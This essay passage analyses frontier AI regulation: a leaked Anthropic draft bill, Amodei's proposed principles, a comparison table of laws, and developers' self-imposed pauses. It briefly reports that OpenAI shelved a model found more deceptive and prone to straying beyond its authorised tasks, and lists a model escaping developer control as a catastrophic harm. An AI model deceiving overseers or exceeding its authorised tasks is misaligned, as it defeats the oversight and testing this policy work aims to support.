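On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case to a federal court. Outside evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

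This draft commits the regulator to the opposite of what the theory requires, because a model in doubt stays on the market and the government carries the burden of proof. If a developer in the running example produced no evidence, its models would be released at a posterior of 0.4 and the public would lose 2 per model.

Such a system could still benefit the public if outside tests were good. If every model took the 95/5 test, one that failed would be 97 per cent likely to be unsafe, and a court that accepted this as proof would block it. The public would then gain 0.26 per model. The quality of the evaluators therefore matters more here than under a rule that refuses doubtful models, and critics found the draft weakest on this point. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the draft has no licensing for evaluators, so they could certify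 themselves. It quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. If competition produced a test that half of unsafe models passed, the public would lose 0.82 per model even if courts blocked every model that failed.

Hashim also objects that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Hashim concludes that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, partly because it would prevent state courts and legislatures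 from suspending such a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. But he thinks its provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The company later said its wording on state laws was not precise enough and would be rewritten. The draft also reflects a reasonable fear that a government with wide discretion to refuse approval could use it against a company it disliked. Hashim notes that the current administration has already targeted Anthropic. But a published rule would address that fear too, since it limits arbitrary refusals as well as lenient approvals.

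Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) proposed considerably stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei opposes a pause in AI development but sets out five principles for legislation, which Stanton describes in more detail. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would run mandatory tests, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as an employee. The other two principles would limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI and how fast abilities advanced across the industry.

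The government could block both releases and internal use if a model posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants such decisions to follow a clear administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret judgements. This would take the choice of test away from developers and give the regulator the power to refuse, but it doesn't specify the threshold for approval. A company could know which office would decide, and by what date, without knowing whether a posterior of 0.9 would be enough.

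The table compares the laws and proposals.

| | Who chooses the tests | What developers must disclose | Approval before release | Decision rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developer, with outside evaluators under the code | Model report to the AI Office, serious incidents | Not required | Developer's own criteria |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Framework, report on each model, serious incidents | Not required | Developer's own thresholds |
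| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | Much as in California | Not required | Developer's own thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Framework and reasons for changing it | Not required | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Developer and self-certified evaluators | Evaluators report imminent risks | Not required | Harm the government must prove to block a model |
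| Amodei's principles | Government or licensed testers | Risk assessments, serious incidents | Government could block release | None stated |

Neither the bill nor the principles will become law soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto it.

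### Promises that developers make to themselves

As long as the law leaves the decision rule to developers, much depends on whether they keep their own promises. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web.

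A safe rival makes it easier for a regulator to refuse a model, because the public still gets most of the benefit, but harder for a developer to keep a promise to hold back its own model, because the rival takes its customers. Amodei now argues along similar lines. Stanton quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk.

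He also argues that competition can spread good practice. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the measure. This may work for measures that are easy to copy, but it is less likely to sustain a long pause, which would hurt a company far more than losing a few recruits.

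Anthropic's current measures are smaller. According to Stanton, the company waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve later models, and has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company can reverse either decision, and outsiders can't learn from either one what test result would stop a release.

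OpenAI, on the other hand, has held back a model without having promised to pause. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This shows that a developer's own tests can sometimes stop a release, even when competition makes holding it back costly.

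OpenAI's delay is weaker evidence that a developer can keep a committed rule, because someone deciding case by case would also refuse a model with bad results. A promise to refuse is hardest to keep when a model looks good but falls just short of the standard. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI fixed its standard before it saw the results. The delay was short too, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.
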